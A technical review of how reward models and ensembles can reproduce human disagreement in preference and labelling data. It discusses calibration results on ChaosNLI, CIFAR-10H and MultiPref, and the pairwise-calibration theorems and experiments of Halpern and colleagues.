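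The correlation was 0.802 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.572 for prompts with several acceptable answers. The average gap between the predicted and estimated shares was 16 percentage points for prompts with one correct answer and 26 for the others. On subjective prompts from the two datasets held out of the model's training, the correlation fell to 0.251, although there were only 34 such pairs. Overconfident predictions would produce this pattern, since a prediction of 90% is nearly right when 95% of people agree and far off when 60% do. However, the estimated shares are three people's guesses about a population rather than counts of actual votes.

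*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also reports weaker correlations with human scores on contested examples. For one 70-billion-parameter reward model, the rank correlation was 0.246 on all 500 examples and 0.108 on the 65% with the most disagreement. Some of that drop may occur because average human scores vary less among contested examples, which would lower the correlation even if the reward model were just as accurate on them.

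### Models that predict a distribution

Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model can distinguish ties from controversial pairs because it gives each response a normal distribution of rewards. A difference of less than 0.5 between two rewards counts as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. If two responses have equal means and independent rewards, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that about 76% of annotators will call them a tie. If both standard deviations are 1.5, it predicts 19% ties and 24% strong preferences in each direction. A single-score model would give both pairs a margin of zero.

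Training matters as well as the form of the output. The version that learned only which response won, ignoring ties and the strength of preferences, had an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref, compared with 0.615 for the version trained on graded preferences. One likely reason is that fixed cut-offs for ties and strong preferences can set the scale of the means and standard deviations, which votes for a winner can't do. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* found that when a model learned from pairwise preferences alone, its predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the standard deviation was not a separate measure of disagreement.

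The AUROC of 0.615 also doesn't show how much the predicted variance contributes, because the published table doesn't give the same model's AUROC computed without the standard deviations.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, do not assume a normal distribution. Their model turns random noise into a reward through a series of small steps, so repeating the process for one response gives a sample of different rewards. They compared these samples with the several human ratings of each response in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the average Wasserstein distance from the human ratings was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution of ratings for every response. For correctness, the model also beat the baseline on this measure but did slightly worse on Jensen-Shannon divergence.

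The samples also fell into separate clusters more often when people disagreed. They did so for 37.6% of responses whose helpfulness ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5% of those at least two points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. As a yes-or-no test for ratings at least two points apart, the presence of clusters has an AUROC of about 0.59, similar to the weaker of Zhang's models trained on graded preferences. Since the samples formed clusters for more than a third of the responses on which people largely agreed, many of the apparent disagreements in the model's output do not match disagreements in the recorded ratings.

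## Tests on other tasks with many labels per item

Some datasets for other tasks have 50 or 100 human labels on every item. If 75% of people would choose one answer, the observed share is typically off by 22 percentage points with four annotators, 6 with 51, and 4 with 100. In the earlier example with evenly spread vote shares, the ceiling on correlations rises from 0.53 for four annotators to 0.76 for ten and 0.94 for 51, so a shortage of votes can't explain a weak correlation on such data.

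For ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues collected 100 labels on each of 4,645 language-inference and commonsense-reasoning items. They chose language-inference items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. With 100 labels, the majority answer changed on 25% of the language-inference items from one source dataset and 32% of those from the other. For one item, annotators judged whether a description of a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones implied that she was listening to music. Three of the five original annotators thought it did, but 93 of the 100 new ones answered that it might or might not be true.

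### Eight image classifiers

Singh and Pakrashi tested whether models disagree on the same items as people. They fine-tuned eight pretrained image classifiers on two datasets. In CIFAR-10H, about 51 people sorted each of 10,000 tiny test photographs of animals and vehicles into one of ten classes. In FER+, up to ten people chose one of eight emotions for each of 3,572 test photographs of faces. Singh and Pakrashi counted each classifier's most probable class as its vote, then compared the entropy of the eight votes with the entropy of the human votes. The rank correlation was 0.315 on CIFAR-10H and 0.421 on FER+.

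They also counted how often each side was unanimous:

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Models and people both unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| Only people split | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Only models split | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Both split | 13.9% | 38.5% |

The 50.4% figure looks worse than it is, because a single dissenter among 51 people counts as a split. On the CIFAR-10H images where people weren't unanimous, the average human entropy is about that of a 47 to 4 vote. Eight people drawn at random from a panel split 47 to 4 would be unanimous about half the time. People disagree much more on FER+, where the average entropy on contested images is close to that of an even split between two emotions.

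The models split about three times as often on images that divided people as on images that didn't (21.6% against 7.2% on CIFAR-10H, and 53.5% against 18.6% on FER+). When the models split, people had usually split too, on 85% of those images in CIFAR-10H and 88% in FER+, so a split among the models is fairly good evidence of human disagreement. Unanimity among the models is poor evidence of human agreement, because people often split when the models didn't. The share of images on which only people split was not far below the 54% on CIFAR-10H and 41% on FER+ expected if the models' splits were unrelated to people's.

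The votes also did badly against the most important baseline, a single model. The entropy of one classifier's predicted probabilities correlated better with human disagreement than the eight votes did for five of the eight classifiers on CIFAR-10H and six of the eight on FER+. Averaging this entropy over all eight classifiers gave correlations of 0.363 on CIFAR-10H and 0.572 on FER+. Counting votes loses a lot of information because all the models agree on 83.5% of CIFAR-10H images, and those images all get a value of zero.

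Singh and Pakrashi attribute the confident unanimity to training on a single label per image, which gives a model no direct sign that people disagreed about that image. For FER+ they used the majority choice as the label. The CIFAR-10 training images came with one label each and no record of a vote. The higher correlation on FER+ doesn't show that majority labels help, because FER+ images divide people far more and the models are less accurate on them. The two MobileNetV3 networks, from the smallest model family, were about 78% accurate on FER+ and 93 to 95% on CIFAR-10H.

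These classifiers also differ more than the members of most reward-model ensembles. They come from three architecture families and several sizes, whereas the reward models in an ensemble often differ only in their random seed. Despite this variety, disagreement between the three families correlated with human disagreement at only 0.174 on CIFAR-10H, compared with 0.471 on FER+. An ensemble that varied only the seed would probably be unanimous even more often, though Singh and Pakrashi did not train one.

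### Human votes inside and outside the ensemble's range

Even if an ensemble's members don't disagree in the way people do, the range of their predictions may still contain the human distribution. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ordinary ensembles of 20 networks. The limits for each possible answer were the lowest and highest probabilities that any member predicted. The ensemble "covered" an item if, for every answer, the share of people who chose it fell between these limits.

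The ranges contained the human distribution on about 45% of items in both ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H. On CIFAR-10H they averaged less than 4 percentage points wide, so the misses are unsurprising. On ChaosNLI they averaged 39 points, and 45% is a poor result because the training labels were random draws from the human votes, which in theory is enough to recover the vote shares. However, ChaosNLI is a small training set for a neural network.

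In a stricter version of the test, an item passes only if some weighted average of the 20 predictions reproduces the human distribution. On ChaosNLI, 30% of items passed. On CIFAR-10H none did, probably in part because many images received no votes for several classes, and a network's predicted probabilities are never exactly zero.

Löhr and colleagues could raise coverage by making the ensemble members differ more. They started each member with a strong bias toward a different answer and stopped training at different points. One such ensemble covered 85% of ChaosNLI items, but its ranges averaged 69 points. Another, with ranges of 37 points, covered 41%, no better than the ordinary ensemble. The extra variety seems to have raised coverage by making the set of predicted distributions bigger, and a set that included every possible distribution would cover every item. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues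 (2026) repeated the comparison in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* with models trained on regular labels, and ordinary ensembles again had low coverage on ChaosNLI.

### Ten seeds on language inference

Zhou and colleagues had earlier tested ensembles on ChaosNLI, but compared only the average prediction with the human votes. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model, ten times with different seeds, mostly on items with one label each. The table gives the predictions' Jensen-Shannon distance from the distribution of 100 human votes, where lower is better. ChaosNLI-S and ChaosNLI-M contain language-inference items, and in ChaosNLI-α people choose which of two events better explains how a short story unfolds.

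| Prediction | ChaosNLI-α | ChaosNLI-S | ChaosNLI-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.321 | 0.383 | 0.302 |
| Single model, averaged over ten seeds | 0.203 | 0.216 | 0.302 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.194 | 0.209 | 0.293 |
| Dropout | 0.188 | 0.195 | 0.273 |
| Recalibration with 100 soft-labelled items | 0.166 | 0.189 | 0.202 |
| A second group of 100 people | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.070 |

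On ChaosNLI-M, a single model's predictions were no closer to the human votes than a uniform guess, even though it picked the majority answer 63% of the time. The ensemble closed about 4% of the gap between the single model and the second group of people. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Gleave and Irving suspected the same of their reward models.

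Dropout creates variety with less computation. It switches off a random tenth of the network's units at each pass, and the prediction is the average over many passes. Raising the rate to 30% on ChaosNLI-M reduced the distance further, to 0.253, because the added noise made the predictions less confident, which helps on items that divide people. But the noise also lowered accuracy from 62% to 50%.

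Recalibration did much better and needs only one model. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. For example, if the model scores one of two answers 2 points higher than the other, that answer gets a probability of 88%, and dividing the scores by 3 lowers it to 66%. The researchers chose the constant that brought predictions closest to the human votes on 100 soft-labelled items, and this closed 43% of the gap on ChaosNLI-M. Accuracy stayed the same because dividing by the constant doesn't change which answer scores highest.

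With only 10 soft-labelled items, the distance was 0.196, slightly better than with 100, although a second measure got slightly worse. Ten items are enough because there is only one number to estimate. The information in the labels matters more than the number of labels. When Zhou and colleagues kept the 100 items but replaced the vote shares with majority choices, the distance rose to 0.235.

This suggests that much of the error was overconfidence. A single constant softens all the predictions at once, so any information about which items divide people must come from the model's existing ranking of the items. The remaining distance of 0.202 is still nearly three times that of the second group of people.

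### Learning from individual annotators

All the models so far learned from labels that didn't show which annotator had chosen what. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept the annotators separate. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled as hate speech or not by about three people from a pool of 18. In one design, they trained a separate model on each person's labels. In another, they trained a single network with a separate output head for each person. They calculated the predicted disagreement on a post as the variance of the 18 predicted labels.

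Each member of this ensemble represents a person. Disagreement among the members correlated better with disagreement among the annotators than two ordinary uncertainty estimates did, one based on the predicted probability of a model trained on majority labels and the other on dropout. The separate models did slightly better than the shared network. On a second dataset, about emotions in Reddit comments, the shared network did better than both ordinary estimates for all six emotions, except for joy when the researchers included annotators who had labelled few comments.

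The improvement may not have come from modelling people individually. Davani and colleagues also trained a single model to predict the amount of disagreement directly. Its correlation was 0.47, similar to that of the shared networks. The ordinary estimates came from models trained only on the majority label, so the comparison can't separate the effect of keeping the minority votes from that of giving each annotator a member. The direct predictor's result suggests that keeping the votes accounts for most of the gain, at least for finding contested posts.

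A correlation of 0.47 may also be near the maximum possible for this data. With three annotators per item, the maximum would be 0.45 if vote shares were evenly spread, as in the earlier example. Hate-speech votes are not evenly spread, so the real maximum could be higher or lower, but with only three votes per item it can't be anywhere near 1.

Separate members predict who would object, which a disagreement score doesn't. But the shared network predicted individual labels better, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 63.2, against 60.9 for the separate models. It also trained in 22 minutes, compared with 158 for the 18 separate models. The separate models did worse because each one learned only from the posts its own annotator had labelled. This dataset averaged about 4,800 labels per person, far more than most preference datasets have.

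*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that models both ensemble disagreement and annotator disagreement. The system first predicts simple attributes of a text, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food, and then uses them to predict an overall label. Five output heads predict each attribute, and the lowest and highest of their probabilities form an interval. A separate output learns to predict human ambiguity from the annotators' labels.

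On restaurant reviews, the trained output correlated with the human measure at 0.785, compared with 0.356 without it. Two methods that estimate ambiguity without annotator disagreement labels reached 0.412 and 0.523. Increasing the number of heads from 3 to 15 raised the correlation between their variance and the model's mistakes from 0.189 to 0.312, but did not improve the ambiguity estimate.

The model may have reached 0.785 partly by detecting which topics a review leaves out. The human measure here is the share of annotators who answered "unknown" about an attribute. If a review never mentions noise, everyone may answer "unknown", which gives the highest possible score to an item on which people agree completely. Learning from annotators still had an advantage on a hate-speech dataset and the Reddit emotions, where this problem doesn't arise in the same way, but the advantage was smaller.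 The best correlations with annotator disagreement were 0.463 and 0.198, compared with 0.271 and 0.118 for the best baselines.

### How far this applies to preferences

The biggest difference from preference data is that each photograph has a correct label. According to *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), the ambiguous images in CIFAR-10H are typically ones whose low resolution makes several classes plausible. A sharper picture would settle most of these disagreements. Of the 5,044 images on which the eight classifiers were unanimous but people split, the classifiers were wrong on only 8. The dissenting human votes were mostly mistakes, so the classifiers were arguably right not to reproduce the split.

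Whether a long answer is better than a short one is a matter of preference, so it can't be settled the way a sharper image might settle a CIFAR-10H label. If 65% of people prefer the long answer, the other 35% haven't misperceived anything, and an ensemble that votes unanimously for the long answer fails to represent their preference. The CIFAR-10H result is therefore good evidence that models can agree when people don't, but weak evidence about how bad that would be for preferences.

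In one item from ChaosNLI, a language inference dataset, 100 people judged whether "there's a legend here" implies that there is a well-known hero here. Of these, 57 said it does and 42 said the claim might or might not be true, presumably depending on whether they took the legend to be a person. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that modelling such splits doesn't explain why people's interpretations diverge. Modelling splits in preference data doesn't explain them either. Of these tasks, hate speech labelling is probably the closest to moral disagreement over AI responses, but it has the fewest labels per item.

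The number of possible answers matters less than it might seem. With ten classes, the entropies could match even if people split between cat and dog while models split between cat and frog. But people's second choices on CIFAR-10H were mostly similar animals, such as horse for deer. ChaosNLI-α has only two answers, like a preference comparison, and the ensemble's gain over a single model there was just as small as on the three-answer items.

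How divided people are probably matters more. The average majority in the MultiPref preference data is 63%, which is much closer to the contested faces in FER+ than to the 47 to 4 votes in CIFAR-10H, so if either correlation is a guide to reward models, it is more likely the 0.421. Reward models also often learn from individual labels rather than majority choices, which should help them reflect disagreement. But unlike classifiers, they can't fit preferences that run in a cycle.

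The result on recalibration applies most directly to reward models, because the Bradley-Terry model uses the same formula as a classifier with two classes. Dividing a reward model's margins by a constant could bring its predicted probabilities much closer to human vote shares, and the language-inference results suggest that a few dozen well-labelled pairs might be enough to choose the constant. But dividing by a positive constant never changes the sign of a margin, so every member would still vote as before, and any response that dominated another would still dominate it. Changing the votes requires different training, such as fitting the ensemble to soft labels.

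## Ensembles trained to reproduce human vote shares

Recalibration can bring a reward model's probabilities close to human vote shares, but it doesn't change how each ensemble member votes. Halpern and colleagues instead train an ensemble whose members split in the same proportions as people. They want developers to train a separate language model on each member's scores. A developer could then show users answers from several of these models, pick the model that suits a particular user, or choose one at random for each request.

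### Defining pairwise calibration

Each member j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to 1. The member vote share for A over B is the total weight of the members that score A higher:

v = sum of α_j over the members with r_j(x, A) > r_j(x, B)

Write p for the share of the whole population that prefers A. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (v − p)² ≤ ε,

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses that a base language model gives to them. With ε = 0, the calibration is perfect.

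If 75% of people prefer response A in a pair, a single reward model that votes for A has a squared error of (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. This is the lowest error it can have, because it must vote for one response or the other. An ensemble of four equally weighted members has no error if three vote for A and one votes against. The same is true of two members with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 if only the first votes for A.

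The weights also let a small ensemble represent whole rankings. In an example from Micha's *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, two people rank three responses A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. Two ensemble members with weights of two thirds and one third reproduce the vote shares on every pair, including the unanimous votes against C.

The definition counts a margin of 0.01 and a margin of 10 as the same vote, but they have very different effects on a language model trained on the scores. Halpern's group work out the effect in an appendix. If training penalises the language model for departing from its starting point, with strength β, a margin of m multiplies the odds that it gives A rather than B by e^(m/β). If three members have a margin of 0.5 and the fourth has −0.5, and the starting model gives A and B equally often, the four trained models give A an average of 75% of the time at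 β = 0.1 but only 56% at β = 1. Calibrated votes therefore produce calibrated language models only when the penalty is weak or the margins are large.

### Four theorems

Giving every person their own member would produce perfect calibration, but the ensemble would be enormous. For a single prompt with m responses, a smaller ensemble can always match the vote shares exactly. We can write each ranking as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The population's vote shares are a weighted average of these lists, and by Carathéodory's theorem, at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 of the lists are needed to produce the same average. For ten responses, that means at most 46 members.

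Halpern and colleagues prove that finding those members is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. The proof starts from the fact that some sets of vote shares are impossible. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the three shares can add up to at most 200%, as when each is two thirds. Shares of 90% each are therefore impossible. An efficient algorithm for finding calibrated ensembles would also determine which sets of shares are possible. By a known result in optimisation, it would then give an efficient way to minimise any linear function over the possible sets. One such function counts how many of a given list of pairwise orderings a ranking violates, and minimising it is a classic NP-hard problem. The theorem is about exact calibration in the worst case, so good approximations may still be easy to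 find.

The second theorem shows that approximate calibration needs few members. If k people are drawn at random and each member copies one of them, the expected squared error of the members' vote on a pair with a human share of p is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). This is the same formula as the sampling floor for a panel of k annotators. At least one draw must do as well as the average draw, so some ensemble of k members has an error of at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five members are enough for an error of 0.01, and eight are enough for about 0.031. The proof assumes that each person has a fixed preference on every pair. It doesn't provide a training method, because no dataset records a person's preference on every pair.

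A calibrated ensemble could still contain members with views most people reject, but the third theorem limits their weight. A member's disagreement score is the probability that the member and a randomly chosen person prefer different responses in a random pair. Let Φ be the lowest score any reward function can achieve. For any β of at least 2, members with scores above βΦ + (β + 1)√ε together hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight. Removing them leaves an ensemble with an error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

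To prove this, Halpern's group measthe distance between each member's votes and the ensemble's vote shares. That distance equals the member's weighted average rate of disagreement with the other members. Some reward function is close to the ensemble, and Markov's inequality (which limits how much of a distribution can be far above its average) then implies that few members can be many times farther away. Removing members changes any vote share by at most the fraction of the total weight they held.

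The guarantee is weak at realistic values. On the Reddit summaries, the average majority is 84%, so Φ is at least 0.16. With ε = 0.01 and β = 3, the theorem allows members that disagree with people on more than 88% of pairs to hold up to half the weight. Removing them could raise the error to 0.36, whereas an ensemble that always splits evenly never has an error above 0.25.

The disagreement score also measures how unpopular a view is, rather than how extreme it is. If three quarters of people always prefer detailed answers and a quarter always prefer brief ones, the ensemble member that prefers brief answers disagrees with people 75% of the time, three times as often as the member that prefers detailed ones. Removing it as an outlier would raise the error from zero to 0.0625 and leave no member to represent the minority.

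The last theorem concerns how well calibration on N training pairs carries over to new pairs from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the two errors, after allowing for the sampling floor, is at most

√(2d′ ln(eN/d′)/N) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), where d′ = 20(d + 1)k ln(2(d + 1)k).

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns of votes a single reward model can produce. The proof bounds how many patterns a weighted combination of k such models can produce, then applies a standard result from learning theory. For linear output heads on a frozen network, d is at most the number of features, which is 4,096 for Llama-3-8B. An ensemble of eight would need about 12 billion pairs to guarantee a gap below 0.1, and the largest dataset in the experiments has 263,256 pairs. Calibration may well carry over with far less data, but experiments would have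 to test that.

### Fitting one member at a time

Searching for all the members and weights at once would take too much computation, so Halpern and colleagues add members one by one:

1. Train the first reward model on soft labels, minimising the squared difference between the observed human vote share and the model's predicted probability.
2. Count the ensemble's votes on each training pair and subtract the member vote share from the human vote share. The difference is the residual.
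3. Train a new reward model from the same starting point, with the residual as the target for its predicted probability.
4. Add the new model and choose new weights for all the members to minimise the squared error of their votes.
5. Repeat the last three steps until the ensemble reaches a set size or stops improving on validation data.

On the pair where 75% of annotators prefer A, the first model ideally learns a reward margin of 1.10, which gives A a probability of 75%. But its whole vote goes to A, so the member vote share is 100% and the residual is −0.25. The second model is trained to match this residual. Since a probability can't be negative, it gets as close as it can by scoring B far above A. Weighting the two models' votes by 0.75 and 0.25 then brings A's share to 75%, which matches the annotators.

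The loss as printed oddly depends on the order of the two responses. If everyone prefers A and the first member votes for A, the residual is zero, and a target of zero teaches the second model to prefer whichever response comes second in the data. With random ordering, the two cases average to a target of 0.5 plus the residual. The second model then learns a probability of 25% on the 75% pair, so it still votes for B, but its target on the unanimous pair is 0.5, which favors neither response. If it happens to vote against the unanimous choice with a weight of 0.25, it adds an error of 0.0625, which later members or new weights would have to correct.

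### Results on four datasets

The researchers trained an eight-member ensemble on each of four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, the Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM. The votes in PersonalLLM come from reward models. Each member started from a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3-8B language model and was trained for one pass through the data. The researchers compared the ensembles with a bound, the error of a single model that always votes for the more popular response.

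Ensembles of two to four members had lower errors than the bound on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six members. The bound favors the single model in one respect, because no real model could predict with certainty which response will get more votes from a small panel.

Beating the bound is more impressive on some datasets than others, because an ensemble can also do it by predicting shares close to 50%. If k equally weighted members rank responses at random, their expected error is 0.25/k higher than that of a constant 50% prediction. On MultiPref, the constant prediction beats the bound by 0.12, so three random members would be expected to beat the bound too. On HelpSteer2 it would take about 25, and on PersonalLLM and the Reddit summaries no number of random members would be enough. The Reddit result is the best evidence that the members learned something about how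 people split, although that dataset is also the smallest.

The bound ignores the probability that a reward model also outputs. On the 75% pair, a single model with a margin of 1.10 has no error if we read its probability as a forecast of the human vote share. The algorithm trains its first member to produce this forecast, then discards it by counting a full vote for A. Scoring the first member's probabilities on the same test pairs would have shown whether the other seven members add anything. Halpern and colleagues do not report this comparison in the paper or its appendices, and their appendix on metrics treats a single model's output as a yes-or-no choice. The experiments show that several votes can match human vote shares better than one vote, but not that an ensemble is better than one model trained on soft labels.

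An ensemble has an advantage in principle over a single Bradley-Terry model when a prompt has three or more responses. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, a Bradley-Terry model that fits both shares must predict that 90% prefer A to C, because the odds multiply. The real share could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, and an ensemble's votes can match any value in that range. Three equally weighted members can also reproduce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, whereas a Bradley-Terry model fitted to that cycle predicts 50% for every pair. This advantage can't be tested on a dataset like HelpSteer2, which has only two responses per prompt.

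### Whether a member holds anyone's view

Halpern's group describe each member as a coherent viewpoint. Each member is coherent in the sense that it gives every response a score, so its preferences never run in a cycle. But every member after the first learns from the errors of earlier members. It might favour brief answers about cooking and long answers about history only because the earlier members favoured the opposite too strongly, and no person may hold that combination of views. Good calibration wouldn't show that people hold the members' views either, because different populations can produce the same pairwise shares, as Halpern's group acknowledge.

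To find out whether the members had learned different preferences, the researchers had them rank 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts. They measured similarity by Kendall's τ, which is the fraction of pairs that two members rank the same way minus the fraction they rank in opposite ways. The table shows the lowest and highest values that Halpern and colleagues report for any two members, along with the rates of agreement they imply:

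| Training data | Kendall's τ between members | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | −0.33 to 0.69 | 34% to 85% |
| PersonalLLM | 0.15 to 0.35 | 58% to 68% |
| HelpSteer2 | −0.06 to 0.43 | 47% to 72% |
| Reddit summaries | 0.22 to 0.50 | 61% to 75% |

The members clearly differ, but their differences may not match those between people. On MultiPref, the second member's rankings correlate negatively with those of six of the other seven. This could happen if the second member represented a minority view, or if it had only learned to offset the first member's votes. Training noise could also explain some of the differences between members. Eisenstein's group found that reward models trained for the same task often picked different best responses, and Halpern's group did not measure how much members would differ if only the random seed changed.

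The published examples show fairly mild differences. For the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five members all chose cautious answers, which varied in length and in their emphasis on faith or evidence. The first and fifth members chose the same answer to a question about the most difficult sport. The researchers picked these prompts by hand to illustrate the variety.

MultiPref's annotator identifiers would allow a more direct test. For each annotator, a researcher could find the ensemble member that best predicts half of their votes, then test it on the other half. If members represent real viewpoints, that member should predict the second half better than the ensemble's majority vote does. If members only correct each other's errors, it should do little or no better.

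According to the paper, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's split on highly contested or sensitive questions. The paper also acknowledges that matching every pairwise share doesn't guarantee that the right share of members will rank a given response first among several. Pairwise votes don't contain enough information for that, so researchers would need to ask people for full rankings or for their favourite from a larger set.

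No published work appears to have repeated the experiments or supplied the missing comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adopts the paper's use of soft labels but compares its method only with other single models.

### Members trained on different people

Training ensemble members on different people's labels is a more direct way to make them represent people. Resampling usually draws comparisons at random, which spreads each annotator's labels across all the members, so someone who always prefers long answers influences every member about equally. A developer could instead draw annotators at random and give each member all the labels from the people drawn for it.

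The number of people per member strongly affects how closely the ensemble's vote split matches the human one. Suppose 65% of people consistently prefer A, and each member learns its group's vote share accurately. A member votes for A whenever most of its group does, so larger groups exaggerate the majority, just as larger panels do with majority labels. With one annotator per member, 65% of members are expected to vote for A. With 25, 94% are, and with 189, the number Zhang and colleagues report for MultiPref, nearly 100% are.

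Drawing a full-sized panel of annotators for each ensemble member therefore produces near-unanimous votes. The spread of the members' margins then measures how much the result depends on which annotators the developer happened to hire. That is useful to know, but it isn't the disagreement between annotators. To reproduce that disagreement, each member needs to learn from one person or from a group with similar views.

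A single annotator rarely supplies enough data to train a separate model. In Davani and colleagues' hate-speech study, training a separate model for each annotator predicted individual labels less well than a shared network with one output head per person, even with about 4,800 labels per annotator. Grouping annotators eases the shortage but raises the problem of how to choose the groups. Halpern and colleagues object that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that the same person's preferences shift with context.

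The two approaches also need different data. Pairwise calibration needs several votes on each pair but no annotator identifiers. Training ensemble members on different people needs identifiers but only one vote per pair, so it could use a dataset like PRISM, in which no two people rate the same item.

Knowing who cast each vote can matter even for training a single language model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) divides users into types and concludes that one model serves them best by maximising the average reward across types. Pooled votes don't reveal this average. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's for 70% of users, and B's is 4 higher than A's for the other 30%. B's average reward is 0.5 higher, yet the Bradley-Terry formula gives A 52% of the votes. The paper finds that even minimal information about annotators helps. With feedback from every type on each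 comparison, a developer could learn the best model given enough data, but no loss function that trains the language model directly can do this and also use the data efficiently.

### One model with a mean and a variance

A single model can also represent disagreement by predicting a distribution of rewards for each response, as Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance models do. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The predicted share of people who prefer A is then

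Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ now stands for the cumulative normal distribution.

Vote shares can't determine the scale of the means and standard deviations. A human share of 75% only requires that the difference in means divided by the combined standard deviation be 0.67, so the means could differ by 0.67 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or by 6.7 with a combined standard deviation of 10.

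The anchor labels record whether each response exceeds two fixed levels of quality. Set these at −1 and 1, and suppose a response has an 80% chance of exceeding the lower level and a 40% chance of exceeding the higher one. The corresponding points on the standard normal curve are 0.84 and −0.25, so

s = (1 − (−1)) / (0.84 + 0.25) ≈ 1.8 and r = −1 + 0.84s ≈ 0.54.

A response with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 would exceed the lower level 99.9% of the time and the higher one 18% of the time. Because the two levels are fixed, rescaling the means and standard deviations would change these probabilities, so the labels determine the scale. Training minimises the usual loss on soft labels plus a weighted loss for predicting whether each response is of low, medium or high quality.

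The experiments trained models on four datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. These are the results for two of the datasets, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another language model, supplying the quality labels. The error is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities:

| Training data | Model | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench error | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P error |
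|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Mean and variance | 73.2% | 0.201 | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| MultiPref | Mean and variance with anchors | 80.4% | 0.167 | 58.2% | 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean and variance | 78.7% | 0.168 | 60.3% | 0.264 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean and variance with anchors | 83.8% | 0.141 | 61.4% | 0.246 |

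Predicting a variance made little difference without anchors. The model did much better on RewardBench when anchors were added, but on PPE-P the anchored version trained on MultiPref was slightly worse than the plain Bradley-Terry model. Some of the gain may come from what the judge's labels add about which responses are good, rather than from a better variance. Training a Bradley-Terry model with the same labels would have helped to separate the two effects. Both benchmarks record only one preferred response per pair, so these scores don't show whether the predicted variance matches disagreement between people.

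There is some reason to doubt that the predicted spread reflects human disagreement. In the theory, the chance that a response exceeds a level should reflect how people's judgments of it vary. In the experiments, however, a reward model or language model gave each response a single pair of labels, which recorded no disagreement. A network flexible enough to predict all these labels would push the chances toward 0 or 1 and the standard deviations toward zero, however divided people were. Human disagreement enters only through the soft labels.

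When the model chose the best of several responses, subtracting a multiple of the predicted standard deviation from the mean led to choices that a separate, stronger reward model rated higher. Eisenstein's group used the spread of an ensemble in the same way.

A mean and a variance for each response also don't show whether the same people like both responses. Suppose A and B are both long answers that half of people love and half dislike, but B contains a small error, so everyone prefers A. If their means are 0.5 apart and each has a standard deviation of 2, the model predicts that only 57% of people will prefer A. In an ensemble with one member for people who like long answers and another for people who don't, both members could rank A above B and still disagree about whether either is better than a short answer.

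## What a match or a mismatch would show about admissible values

Suppose a developer trains an ensemble whose members split in the same proportions as people on every pair. It would be tempting to treat the members as an admissible set, and to count one response as better only when all of them rank it higher. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Annotators' votes reveal their values.
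2. An ensemble that matches the vote shares contains those values.
3. Values that people hold are admissible.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the ensemble contains admissible values. The conclusion that it is an admissible set requires that it contain all of them. If every annotator likes long answers, the ensemble will rank long answers above short ones, although a preference for short answers is just as admissible. A defender can reply that a wider pool of annotators would supply the missing values, and that the direction of the error is known, since a set with missing values ranks too many pairs and never too few. This reply is fair, but it makes the conclusion depend on who the annotators were.

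### Whether votes reveal values

Split votes can come from mistakes, different readings of the prompt and inconsistency, as well as from different values. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* shows how little an anonymous forced choice reveals about which of these is the cause. A 65–35 vote in favor of response A could come from two groups with firm, opposing preferences, or from people who each choose A 65% of the time. It could also come from a population where 30% firmly prefer A and the other 70% cannot say which response is better and choose at random, giving A another 35%. All three populations produce the same votes, so collecting more votes of this kind cannot tell them apart.

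Different kinds of disagreement call for different treatment. A developer could reasonably average out inconsistent judgments, give different answers to two camps that each hold a firm view, and have the system ask a question or abstain where people cannot choose.

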